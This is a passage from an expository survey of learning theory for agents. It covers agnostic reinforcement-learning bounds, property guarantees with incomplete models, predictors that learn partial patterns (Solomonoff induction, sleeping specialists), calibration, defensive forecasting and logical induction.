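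Hopkins and colleagues also list an earlier result of the same kind for online learning, where the learner must label each example as it arrives. But they show that the equivalence can fail when labels are real numbers. A class can encode the identity of each hypothesis in the exact values of its labels, so that one noiseless example identifies the hypothesis, but a little noise destroys that information.

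Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from rewards, is much harder. The agent's own actions determine what data it sees, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, an overview of open problems, gives the example of an agent that turns left or right H times, with a reward hidden at the end of one path. The policy class consists of all fixed sequences of turns, of which there are about a billion when H = 30. With a billion classifiers, about 5,200 examples are enough to come within 0.1 of the best with 99% confidence. The agent needs about half a billion attempts on average to find the reward, for the same reason as in the password game.

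Researchers have looked for conditions that avoid this. Li studies the "spanning capacity" of a policy class, which measures how widely its policies can spread through an environment in the worst case. If the learner can sample the result of any action in any state, this capacity determines how much data agnostic learning needs. But if the learner has to reach each state by acting, a low spanning capacity is not enough to keep that amount small.

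Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) prove in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that letting the learner return to any state it has already seen doesn't solve the problem either, even if the class contains the optimal policy. They do get a positive result for environments with complicated observations but few underlying states, provided that the learner can also start from a suitably varied set of states. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) get other positive results in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* by restricting the policy class. Roughly, they assume that if no small change within the class can improve a policy, then that policy is already close to the best in the class.

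The result closest to Kosoy's formula comes from Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*. Their agent describes each situation and action by d numbers and estimates future reward as a weighted sum of them. Their measure of misfit, the inherent Bellman error I, concerns looking one step ahead. It is the largest error that arises when the agent takes any estimate of this form, works out what it implies one step earlier, and fits another weighted sum to the result. Over K episodes of H steps each, the regret is at most about

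H·d·√K + H·√d·I·K

Suppose H = 10, d = 25, I = 0.001 and the total reward per episode is between 0 and 1. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the permanent loss is 0.05 per episode, and the loss due to learning falls to the same level after 25 million episodes. Zanette and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in general, but they leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the bound.

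The drawback Kosoy sees in the agnostic approach is that, as far as she can tell, Bayes-optimality doesn't imply agnostic bounds, though it does imply ordinary regret bounds in learnable classes. She proposes to recover the connection to Bayes-optimality by translating agnostic bounds into her theory of incomplete hypotheses.

A simple version of this translation uses the property "the environment is within distance δ of hypothesis ν", where distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event under any policy. Because values lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for ν achieves a value in any such environment at most δ below its value in ν. V(P) is therefore at least the best value in ν minus δ. The best value in the true environment is at most δ above the best value in ν, so an agent that secures V(P) has a regret of at most 2δ. A property guarantee can thus include an agnostic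 one, but it can also use properties unrelated to overall distance.

### One reliable action in an unpredictable world

Suppose action A gives a reward of at least 0.6 on average after any history. Action B gives a reward of 1 on half the steps and 0 on the others, following a rule too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to capture. If A's average reward is exactly 0.6, someone who knew the rule could average 0.8 by choosing B whenever its reward would be 1 and A the rest of the time.

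A realizable guarantee ensures that the agent will approach 0.8 if its class contains the true environment. The class doesn't contain it, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the agent might settle on B and average 0.5.

An agnostic guarantee based on distance is not much better. Suppose the nearest hypothesis treats the payments from B as fair coin tosses. If the agent plays B ten times, this hypothesis gives the actual results a probability of 1/1024, and the distance between hypothesis and truth is 0.999. The resulting bound on regret is about 2, but regret can't exceed 1. The distance counts every failure to predict B, although an agent that plays A doesn't need to predict B.

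If C contains the property "A yields at least 0.6", then V(P) is 0.6, because the property is compatible with B yielding nothing. The property guarantee ensures that the agent's average will approach at least 0.6, but doesn't cover the further 0.2 that would require knowing the rule.

An agnostic guarantee over policies also ensures 0.6 if "always play A" is in the policy class. More generally, the best policy for P earns at least V(P) whenever P holds, so an agent that does as well as every such policy satisfies the property guarantee. The property guarantee does not imply the agnostic one. If B averaged 0.7 for reasons that no property in C captures, an agent competing with "always play B" would have to earn 0.7, while the property guarantee would require only 0.6.

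Property guarantees are attractive mainly because they demand less of the agent, which only has to match rewards that some usable property would have led it to expect. In the slot machine example, the agent cannot find the best machine, but it can match the best true straight line in two tries. A bad choice of C loses this advantage. For example, if C contains every possible password, the property guarantee is as hard to meet as the agnostic one.

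### Should the guarantee concern predictions or rewards?

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has debated with Kosoy whether guarantees about reward leave out something basic. Demski agrees that agents ultimately care about reward, but points out that they can learn a great deal just by watching. They can check predictions constantly, even when feedback on a plan may be rare. In the password game, an agent that sees someone else type the password can get in on its first attempt.

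Demski also raises a difficulty for his own position. A designer could judge strategies only by the reward they earn, and a successful strategy might build its own predictive model. A theorem about regret might then show no benefit from explicit prediction, apart from a better initial choice of strategies. He suspects this is a weakness of the usual theorems, because learning from prediction seems central to intelligence. He makes a similar case for logical reasoning, which lets an agent practise on imaginary problems before it meets real ones.

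Kosoy replies that a theory should start from what an agent must achieve, since we know much less about how intelligent agents work inside. Her criterion is defined only by expected reward, but the algorithms she uses to satisfy it rely on Thompson sampling, which requires models of the environment. Prediction therefore matters because it helps the agent earn reward. She isn't convinced that logic helps in a comparable way, and suggests giving the agent access to a computer so it can run programs and learn from their results.

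*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* applies the same standard to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Logical induction's guarantees concern beliefs rather than success in the world, and they don't usefully indicate how long learning takes.

Kosoy has the stronger case on the final standard, because Leike's biased-coin example shows that an agent can predict as well as possible and still turn down a good bet. But Demski's point matters for learning speed, because an agent that learns only from its own rewards may need half a million attempts to discover what it could have learned by watching once. A reward guarantee with a good time limit would have to account for this.

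### Do successful agents need a full model anyway?

Partial hypotheses would save little if every successful agent had to contain a complete model of its environment. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves a result that seems to support this idea. It considers an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of up to n subgoals, and that achieves every such goal with probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can query this agent's policy can recover approximate probabilities for every transition in the environment. For small δ and large n, the error scales roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

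The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose an action opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent must commit to either "at most k openings in ten tries" or "more than k openings". An ideal agent chooses "more than k" for k up to 2 and "at most k" from 3 onwards. This switching point shows that the probability is around 0.3, and more tries give a more precise estimate.

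The theorem needs strong assumptions. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must see the state fully, be able to get from any state to any other, and follow a deterministic policy. It must also do well on goals that involve several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no model. Even a capable agent may know little about rare transitions.

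*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes several of these assumptions. The agent may randomize its actions and needs low regret only on average over a set of test goals. If one choice succeeds with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, an agent that picks the worse one 10% of the time loses about 7% of its possible success. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can pick the worse choice when the difference is clear. Nayebi also shows that when the agent sees only part of the state, its memory must distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions on the tests. But no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

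*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original theorem to random policies and partly hidden states, and gives an extreme example of this limit. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best policies don't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover those probabilities from the agent's behaviour.

These theorems give some support to both sides of the debate between Demski and Kosoy. Predictive knowledge seems essential for broad competence, but a designer who demands enough competence gets that knowledge without requiring it separately. The theorems don't show that an agent needs a complete model to benefit from one property. In the example with the reliable action, an agent that always plays A satisfies the guarantee even though its policy contains no information about the rule behind B.

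The theorem of Richens and colleagues also implies that an agent too small to store even an approximate model of its environment can't be good at every long goal there. A guarantee for such an agent has to cover a narrower range of achievements, and a class of exploitable properties is one way to specify that range.

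## Can a predictor learn one simple pattern in a sequence it cannot model?

Suppose a predictor watches a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 1. The odd-numbered bits can be anything, and none of the predictor's hypotheses describes them. A person would soon notice the pattern and predict the even bits with confidence. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists a similar sequence, in which each even bit repeats the odd bit before it, as an unsolved problem for Solomonoff induction (forecasting with a Solomonoff prior). Both sequences are simple tests of a property guarantee for prediction, because the pattern in the even bits takes almost no computation to use.

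### How a mixture misses the pattern

An ordinary Bayesian mixture can fail this test because each of its hypotheses must assign a probability to every bit. Suppose a mixture has two hypotheses with equal prior weight. H1 gives each even-numbered bit a 0.99 chance of being 1 and treats the odd-numbered bits as fair coin tosses. H2 predicts the odd-numbered bits with certainty and treats the even-numbered bits as fair coin tosses. If H2 is right about the odd-numbered bits, the log losses in bits are as follows, with a combined hypothesis for comparison.

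| Hypothesis | Loss on each odd bit | Loss on each even bit | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1 | 0.0145 | 1.0145 |
| H2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Combined | 0 | 0.0145 | 0.0145 |

If the mixture contains only H1 and H2, each pair of bits shifts the odds slightly towards H2. After 1,000 pairs, the odds are about 23,000 to 1 in favour of H2, so the mixture assigns a probability of about one half to the next even bit being 1. This never improves, even though every even bit so far has been 1 and H1 predicts them almost perfectly.

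The log₂(1/w) bound still holds here, since the mixture's total loss is at most one bit more than H2's. But the bound applies only to the total over all the bits, so good forecasts of the odd bits can make up for poor forecasts of the even ones. Rare patterns are even easier to miss. If only one bit in a hundred follows the pattern, a hypothesis that ignores it can have a lower total loss than one that predicts only the pattern. It just has to predict the other 99 bits correctly 56% of the time and assign those predictions 56% probability.

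Adding the combined hypothesis to the mixture fixes this forecast. Even with a prior weight of one in a million, the combined hypothesis outweighs H2 after about 20 pairs, and the forecast for the even bits rises to 0.99. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. If a sequence has ten separate parts and there are ten candidate rules for each, the designer needs only 100 rules but ten billion combinations. And if no available hypothesis describes the odd bits correctly, no combination can describe the whole sequence correctly.

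### What Solomonoff induction can learn

A Solomonoff prior already contains all the computable combinations. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if its forecasts converge to the correct ones on all computable patterns, but a pattern here is an entire sequence. If no program generates the odd bits, the usual convergence theorem doesn't apply. At any moment, many programs fit the bits so far and disagree about the next one. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a variant of its Morse code example in which the odd bits spell out a series of false warnings, each saying that a certain even bit will be an exception. It isn't obvious that the predictor would learn to ignore these warnings.

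Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that Solomonoff's predictor can learn a simple pattern in a sequence it cannot model, as long as its probabilities are normalised. Normalisation matters because some programs print a string x and then halt or run forever without printing more. The programs that continue with 0 or 1 therefore have less total weight than all the programs that print x. The unnormalised predictor treats the difference as a probability that the sequence will end. The normalised predictor divides by the weight of the programs that continue, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 sum to 1.

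The theorem concerns any computable rule that, after each history, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions and they are all correct, the probability that the normalised predictor assigns to the correct bit at those positions goes to 1. This holds whatever the other bits are.

The proof compares the weights of the two possible continuations. Suppose x is the history so far and the rule correctly predicts a 1.

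1. Any program that prints x followed by 0 breaks the rule for the first time at that 0. Another program can run it, watch for the first break and stop there. So the total weight on the wrong bit is at most a constant times the weight of programs that print exactly x0 and halt.
2. Changing the last bit of a program's output takes only a few extra instructions. So the weight on the wrong bit is also at most a constant times the weight of programs that print exactly x1 and halt.
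3. The weight on the correct bit comes from all programs whose output begins with x1, including those that continue. Along any infinite sequence, programs that halt exactly at the current position have a vanishing share of this weight. The ratio of wrong to right therefore goes to zero.

The last step is easiest to see for a sequence of ones. A program that prints exactly a million ones has to specify the number, while a program that prints ones forever does not. For the general case, Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished result by Steffen Lempp and three others.

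The unnormalised predictor can fail even when each even bit repeats the one before. To show this, Lattimore and colleagues build strings after which most programs print nothing more. They pick a number n and extend a string one bit at a time. Whenever adding one bit would give a string with weight above 2^−n, they add the opposite bit. Each step removes at least 2^−n of the remaining weight, so the process must stop, and the two possible continuations then have a combined weight of at most 2^(1−n). But a short program can carry out the same process given only n, so the string itself has much more weight. For n = 100, ignoring constant factors, the string has a weight of at least about 2^−13, while its continuations have a combined weight of at most 2^−99.

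Joining such strings together and writing every bit twice gives a sequence that follows the repetition rule. The unnormalised predictor repeatedly gives the correct bit at an even position a probability clearly below 1, because it also assigns probability to the sequence ending. The failure is fairly mild, since the probability of the correct bit stays above some positive constant and the probability of the wrong bit goes to zero.

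### How quickly it learns

When a program of k bits generates the whole sequence, the probabilities that Solomonoff induction gives to wrong bits add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. Lattimore and colleagues hoped for a similar bound for partial patterns, proportional to the length of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show that no such bound exists, even for the pattern in which every even bit is 0. For infinitely many lengths N, there is a sequence of N bits on which the errors at even positions add up to at least a constant times

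log N / (log log N)²

This grows extremely slowly, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the total never grows much faster than (log N)². They also prove that, for each pattern, the sum of squared errors stays below a fixed limit. Errors whose squares have a finite sum must go to zero, so this gives a second proof of the 2011 theorem. A second proof is useful because Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of the result by Lempp and colleagues.

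For a rule with a program of k bits, the bound on the sum of squared errors grows as k⁴·4^k, which for k = 20 is more than 10^17 before constants. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether this exponential growth is necessary in general. They get a much better bound for classification, in which the predictor sees an example and forecasts its label. If the program for the labels runs within a fixed time limit, the sum grows only as k³(log k)⁴, or about 3 million for k = 20.

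"Learning guarantees without realizability" illustrates this with a program that tells black-and-white films from colour ones. The labelling rule is fairly simple, but a realistic probability distribution over films might be very complex, and it isn't even clear what "realistic" would mean. The bound depends only on the labelling rule, so the predictor can learn that rule without a good model of films.

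### When the pattern itself is random

Lattimore and colleagues left open whether Solomonoff induction can also learn random patterns. Suppose each even bit is 1 with probability 0.7, independently of everything else, and the odd bits are arbitrary. If Solomonoff induction learns this pattern, its forecasts for the even bits will converge to 0.7. The 2011 proof doesn't cover this case because it depends on recognising the first bit that breaks the rule, and a random rule allows either value for each even bit. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* conjectures that the forecasts converge but suggests that a proof would probably be hard.

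*two questions about solomonoff induction* describes a version in which a fair coin determines the odd bits and an opponent chooses each even bit after seeing all the earlier ones. The question is whether the forecasts for the coin tosses still converge to one half.

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) answers the question for a modified predictor but says it remains open for the ordinary one. The modified predictor combines reflective oracles with an older method for handling rules that abstain.

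### Letting rules abstain

The trouble with H1 and H2 was that each hypothesis had to forecast even the bits it couldn't usefully predict. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997), Freund, Schapire and colleagues studied rules that don't have to forecast every bit. They call such a rule a specialist, and describe it as awake when it makes a forecast and asleep when it doesn't. One application is sorting news articles by topic. Each specialist is assigned one word and makes a forecast only when that word appears in the article. There may be around 100,000 specialists, but only a few are awake for any one article.

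Their version of Bayes' rule works as follows. At each step:

1. The predictor averages the forecasts of the specialists that are awake, in proportion to their weights.
2. After seeing the outcome, it multiplies the weight of each awake specialist by the probability that specialist gave to the outcome, divided by the probability the predictor gave to it.
3. It leaves the weights of the sleeping specialists alone.

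The second step redistributes weight among the awake specialists without changing their total. So when other specialists do well on an odd bit, they can't take weight from a specialist that forecasts only the even bits.

In the earlier example, the designer can split H1 and H2 into four equally weighted specialists, two for the odd bits and two for the even bits. After ten pairs of bits, the specialist that gives even bits a 0.99 chance of being 1 has 99.9% of the weight held by the two even-bit specialists. The predictor now forecasts both odd and even bits well, although the designer never wrote down a single hypothesis that does both.

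The log₂(1/w) bound now applies to each specialist separately, over the steps at which it is awake. A specialist's weight doubles whenever it loses one bit less than the predictor, and its weight cannot exceed 1. So a specialist that starts with weight w can beat the predictor by at most log₂(1/w) bits in total over those steps. With 1,024 equally weighted specialists, the bound is 10 bits.

Suppose one of the 1,024 specialists always forecasts a 1 at even positions with certainty. The predictor then loses at most 10 bits over all the even positions, however long the sequence is. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most ten times at even positions. The probabilities it gives to the wrong bit at even positions add up to less than 7. A modest set of specialists therefore gives a guarantee for this pattern that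 normalised Solomonoff induction lacks.

These bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the outcomes and decides which specialists are awake. But they are agnostic, so a bound relative to a specialist that forecasts poorly guarantees very little. Freund and colleagues also point out that there may be no specialist that is always awake, and so no single best one to compare the predictor with overall. They therefore prove a more general bound that compares the predictor with any fixed weighting of the specialists.

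### Abstaining inside Solomonoff induction

The specialist method is equivalent to an ordinary Bayesian mixture in which each sleeping specialist makes the same forecast as the predictor. Bayes' rule then leaves a sleeping specialist's weight unchanged, because it predicts exactly as well as the mixture. To use this idea in Solomonoff induction, a program would have to compute the predictor's forecasts and copy them. An ordinary program can't do this, because the forecasts are only limit-computable.

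Reflective oracles remove this obstacle. Kusum's predictor is a Solomonoff-style mixture of programs that share one such oracle, which they can use to obtain the predictor's forecasts. Given a rule for the even bits, she constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule at even positions and copies the predictor's forecasts at odd positions. This hypothesis is in the predictor's class, so it has positive prior weight. Its losses at odd positions equal the predictor's, so the usual bound limits how much better the rule can do than the predictor at even positions.

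The argument works for random rules too, and for rules that give only a range of probabilities. Suppose a computable rule gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability that the next bit is 1. Where it abstains, the limits are 0 and 1. Kusum proves that if the true probabilities always stay within these limits, the predictor's forecasts approach the permitted range with probability 1. If d(t) is the distance from the forecast to the range at step t, then

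2 · E[Σ d(t)²] ≤ (K + C) ln 2

where E is the expected value, K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the limits, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If K + C is 100, for example, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is less than about 3,500.

This settles the random case for the modified predictor. If even bits are 1 with probability 0.7, both limits are 0.7 at even positions, so the forecasts there converge to 0.7. The odd bits don't need to be computable, even with the oracle. But Kusum's result doesn't transfer to ordinary Solomonoff induction, because the hypothesis in her proof must be able to copy the predictor's forecasts.

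### Forecasting with incomplete models

Some useful facts about a sequence don't fit the specialist method, in which a forecast is a complete set of probabilities for the next observation. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the example of a sequence of numbers from 0 to 3 in which the next number is always odd. A specialist would have to assign probabilities to 1 and 3, but the rule doesn't determine them.

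Another of her examples is a noisy sensor with three possible readings. It gives a random reading with probability 0.3 and otherwise reports the true state, so each reading has a probability of at least 0.1 whatever process the sensor observes. A predictor can use this without knowing anything about the process.

Kosoy represents such facts as incomplete models, which are convex sets of probability distributions over infinite sequences. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The incomplete model for the even-bits sequence contains every distribution in which the even bits are certain to be 1, however the odd bits behave. The predictor must produce a single distribution over the whole future after each history.

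Her theorem states that, given a countable list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster that learns to match any model in the list containing the true distribution. With probability 1, the distance between the forecast and that model, updated on the history so far, goes to zero. If the true distribution belongs to several models, the forecast approaches all of them. This holds even if an adversary chooses the observations in response to the forecasts, provided that the choices stay within the model.

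When the number of possible observations is finite, updating a model is straightforward: we condition each distribution in the set on the history, keeping only those that gave the history a positive probability. With continuous observations, the updated set can be harder to define. Kosoy's conditions ensure that it is large enough to include the true forecast, but they also allow it to be too large. The theorem would still hold if the updated set contained every possible distribution, but it would then be useless.

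The proof treats forecasts as market prices. Each model has imaginary gamblers whose bets make money on average if the model is true and the prices disagree with it. A fixed-point theorem shows that prices can be set so that the gamblers as a group make no net profit, whatever happens. No gambler can then win an unlimited amount, as one would if the forecasts kept disagreeing with a true model. Kosoy adapted this method from logical induction. The result gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy leaves aside how much computation the forecaster would need.

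### Why convergence is weaker than merging of opinions

Kosoy measures the distance between two distributions with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth spread over the possible futures, the distance is roughly the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where moving earth between similar futures takes little work. In her example with bits, two futures that differ in the next bit are at distance 1, and the distance halves for each bit on which they agree before they first differ. A difference that first appears ten bits later therefore counts 1/1024 as much.

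She measures these distances from the present. If she measured them from the start of the sequence, any two futures consistent with a long history would be very close, because they would share all the bits seen so far. Every forecast would then converge to every model consistent with the history, and the theorem would be trivial.

Merging of opinions is stronger because it also covers events that depend on the infinite future. Under Kosoy's theorem, the forecast becomes reliable for any fixed number of steps ahead, but it may remain wrong about the distant future. Suppose that after seeing n pairs of the even-bits sequence, a predictor gives each future even bit an independent 1/n chance of being 0. After 1,000 pairs, it gives the pattern a 99% chance of lasting for the next ten pairs, but less than a 0.01% chance of lasting for the next 10,000. As n grows, its forecasts converge in Kosoy's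 sense, but it always gives the pattern zero probability of lasting forever.

This weakness may not matter much for an agent that discounts future rewards, because its expected reward hardly depends on the distant future. Kosoy's theorem lets the designer choose how quickly the distance between futures shrinks, and so how far ahead the forecasts must be reliable. But the designer must choose in advance, because the forecaster depends on that choice.

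## Can forecasts pass every test that is cheap to run?

The prediction results so far compare a forecaster with something that describes the data, such as a hypothesis, a specialist or an incomplete model. Another approach uses tests, which are procedures that check for a systematic mismatch between forecasts and outcomes. For example, a test might compare the average forecast at even positions with the share of 1s there. The aim is a forecaster that passes every test that is easy to compute. Its forecasts don't have to be true, and most of the theorems assume nothing about where the data come from.

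### Calibration

The oldest test of this kind is calibration. A rain forecaster is calibrated if, for each probability p it uses, rain falls on a fraction p of the days given that probability. Suppose a forecaster says 30% on 60 days and 80% on 40 days. It is perfectly calibrated if rain falls on 18 of the 60 days and 32 of the 40. If rain falls on 18 of the 60 but only 24 of the 40, the forecaster is off by 8 days in 100, a calibration error of 0.08.

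Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster is certain, by its own prior, that it will be calibrated in the long run. In 1985 David Oakes and Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence. An opponent who can compute the forecast can make it rain when the forecast is below 0.5 and keep the day dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5. Days with the same forecast all have the same weather, so the errors don't cancel and the calibration error stays at 0.5 or more.

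Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a solution in 1998 in which the forecaster draws each forecast at random. The opponent may know the probabilities of the draw but has to choose the weather before seeing which forecast is drawn. With high probability, the forecaster is close to calibrated in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. For each value, it tracks the excess, which is the number of rainy days so far among the days given that forecast, minus the number those forecasts implied. The excess can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%. So either some value has an excess of zero, or there are two neighbouring values where the lower has a positive excess and the higher a negative one.

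If the excess is +6 at 40% and −3 at 50%, the forecaster says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The sum of the squared excesses rises by less than 0.7 on average, whether or not it rains. If the forecaster were certain to say 40%, the opponent could raise the sum by 7.56 by making it rain. Because the sum grows slowly, the excesses stay small compared with the number of days, and a finer grid of forecast values makes them even smaller.

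### Many checking rules

Calibration alone is a weak test. In the first example it rained on 50 of the 100 days, so a forecaster that said 50% every day would also have been perfectly calibrated. A stricter test adds checking rules. Each rule uses the history to select some of the steps, such as the even-numbered ones or those that follow two 1s in a row, and the forecaster must also be calibrated on those steps.

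Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a randomising forecaster can satisfy any countable list of such rules, which can include every rule that a computer program can express. Suppose again that every even bit is 1 and the odd bits are arbitrary. A forecaster calibrated on the even steps must give nearly all even bits a probability close to 1, and it needs no hypothesis about the odd bits.

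Sandroni showed in another 2003 paper that if a test uses a finite amount of data, and a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass it, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the data can also almost certainly pass it on every sequence by randomising. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the data. If the opponent had to reveal the true probabilities first, the forecaster could pass by repeating them. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the order of play doesn't matter when both sides can randomise, so the forecaster can do equally well without being told the probabilities.

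Such a test therefore can't reliably tell experts from impostors. But the result helps an agent that can't represent its environment, because wherever the agent's decisions depend only on what the tests check, forecasts that pass are as useful as true ones.

### Defensive forecasting

In 2005 Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer showed that a forecaster doesn't need to randomise if the tests are continuous. They describe a test as a gambler who bets against the forecasts. Each ticket pays 1 if the next bit y is 1 and nothing if it is 0, and the forecast p is the price of a ticket. The gambler announces in advance how many tickets S(p) to buy at each price, where a negative number means selling. The gambler's gain is

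S(p) · (y − p)

If S is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent a gain. If S(p) is zero at some price, the forecaster chooses that price and the gambler doesn't bet. For example, a gambler who believes that the chance of a 1 is 70% might buy 7 − 10p tickets, and the forecaster then says 0.7. If S is positive at every price, the forecaster says 1, and a ticket that costs 1 can't make a profit. If S is negative at every price, the forecaster says 0. Vovk and his colleagues call this method defensive forecasting.

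The opponent in the proof by Oakes and Dawid corresponds to a gambler who buys at any price below 0.5 and sells at 0.5 or above. This strategy jumps from buying to selling at 0.5, so the gambler bets at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others has to bet nothing at some price in between. In effect, a continuous test can't treat forecasts of 0.4999 and 0.5 as completely different.

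The same idea handles many tests at once. Let each test f assign a number between −1 and 1 to every history and forecast, and let its error E be the running total of f · (y − p). The forecaster combines the tests into one gambler, who buys Σ E · f(p) tickets, and chooses p so that this gambler can't gain. If there are k tests, the sum of the squared errors grows by at most k per step, so after T steps no error exceeds √(k·T). With 100 tests and a million steps, the average error on each test is at most 0.01. A version that gives exponentially more weight to the tests with the largest errors replaces k with roughly the logarithm of k. This version can handle a million tests about as well, but it has to evaluate all of them at every step.

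How good the forecasts are depends on which tests the designer chooses. Suppose the only test is whether the average forecast at even positions matches the share of 1s there. If 70% of the even bits are 1, the method passes by switching between forecasts of 0 and 1 that average 0.7. To get individual forecasts close to 0.7, the designer has to add tests that check steps with high forecasts separately from steps with low ones, as calibration does.

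### Logical induction

The lists of tests so far were either finite or simply given. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a much larger set, which contains every betting strategy that a program can produce in polynomial time. The paper is about uncertainty in mathematics. For example, someone who knows how to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π may not know whether it is a 7. Probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the axioms, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Demski and Garrabrant give this as one reason why an agent inside its world can't learn by Bayes' rule alone.

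The setting resembles a stock market:

1. On each day n, the forecaster gives every mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
2. A separate process slowly publishes theorems. It might publish, on day n, everything that has a proof of at most n characters.
3. A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell at the current prices. It must finish in a time polynomial in n, and its orders must depend continuously on the prices.

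A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. More exactly, if we value the trader's cash and shares each day in every way consistent with the theorems published so far, these values must have a lower bound but no upper bound across all days. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents. A trader that buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the proof appears, and then makes 50 cents a day forever. The forecaster is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices.

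Traders can profit without waiting for a proof of the statement they buy. Suppose it is a theorem that at least one of two statements is true, but neither has a proof of its own. A trader that buys ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents pays $5 for shares that must be worth at least $10 together. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat the purchase without limit.

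Traders don't have to be forecasters, unlike the hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture. A trader can buy both a statement and its negation when their prices add up to much less than 1, without using the statement's meaning. The market can combine many small pieces of knowledge like this, and Kosoy's forecaster for incomplete models uses the same principle.

### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

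The prices and the traders' orders depend on each other. Garrabrant and colleagues resolve this circularity with a fixed-point argument, which extends defensive forecasting to many statements at once.

First consider a single trader. The forecaster starts with any prices, then raises the price of each statement the trader would buy and lowers the price of each one it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. This adjustment is a continuous function of the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. The forecaster approximates these prices by trying fractions until the trader's possible profit on day n is at most 2^−n dollars, which keeps the trader's total profit below $1.

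The forecaster next combines all polynomial-time traders into one. It lists them and lets trader number k start on day k. It makes a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b, and scales down each copy's orders so that the copy can't lose more than b dollars. It then multiplies each copy's orders by 2^(−k−b) and adds them all up. These weights keep the combined losses below a fixed limit. If any trader could exploit the market, some copy of it could too, and so could the combined trader, because even a small fraction of an unlimited gain is unlimited. But the forecaster sets its prices so that the combined trader can't exploit the market, which means that no individual trader can either.

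Continuity also resolves the kind of paradox that reflective oracles avoid by randomising. An example is the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents", which would have no stable price if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. Because their strategies are continuous, traders stop betting at some price close to 50 cents, and the market settles there.

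### What the prices learn

Any pattern that a trader could profit from must eventually show up in the prices. For example, the price of each statement must converge. If it kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

The market can also learn a pattern long before anyone could check it. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. For each input n, the statement "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2" is short, but the only way to prove it may be to run the program for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1, no matter how much later the proofs arrive. If the price kept dropping below 99 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect the profit.

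In some sequences, the only pattern to find is a frequency. The standard example is the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7. A trader can calculate the nth digit in polynomial time, so prices must eventually reflect it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore choose positions using Ackermann's function, which grows much too fast for a trader to do this. Suppose one in ten of these digits is a 7 and no trader can single out days on which the frequency differs. Then the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. If it kept returning to 12 cents, a trader could sell shares at that price and pay out $1 on about one in ten of them. It would gain 2 cents a share on average, provided that it kept its unsettled bets small. The forecaster settles on 10% because no polynomial-time trader can profit from that price, even though the digits are not random and have no true probability to discover.

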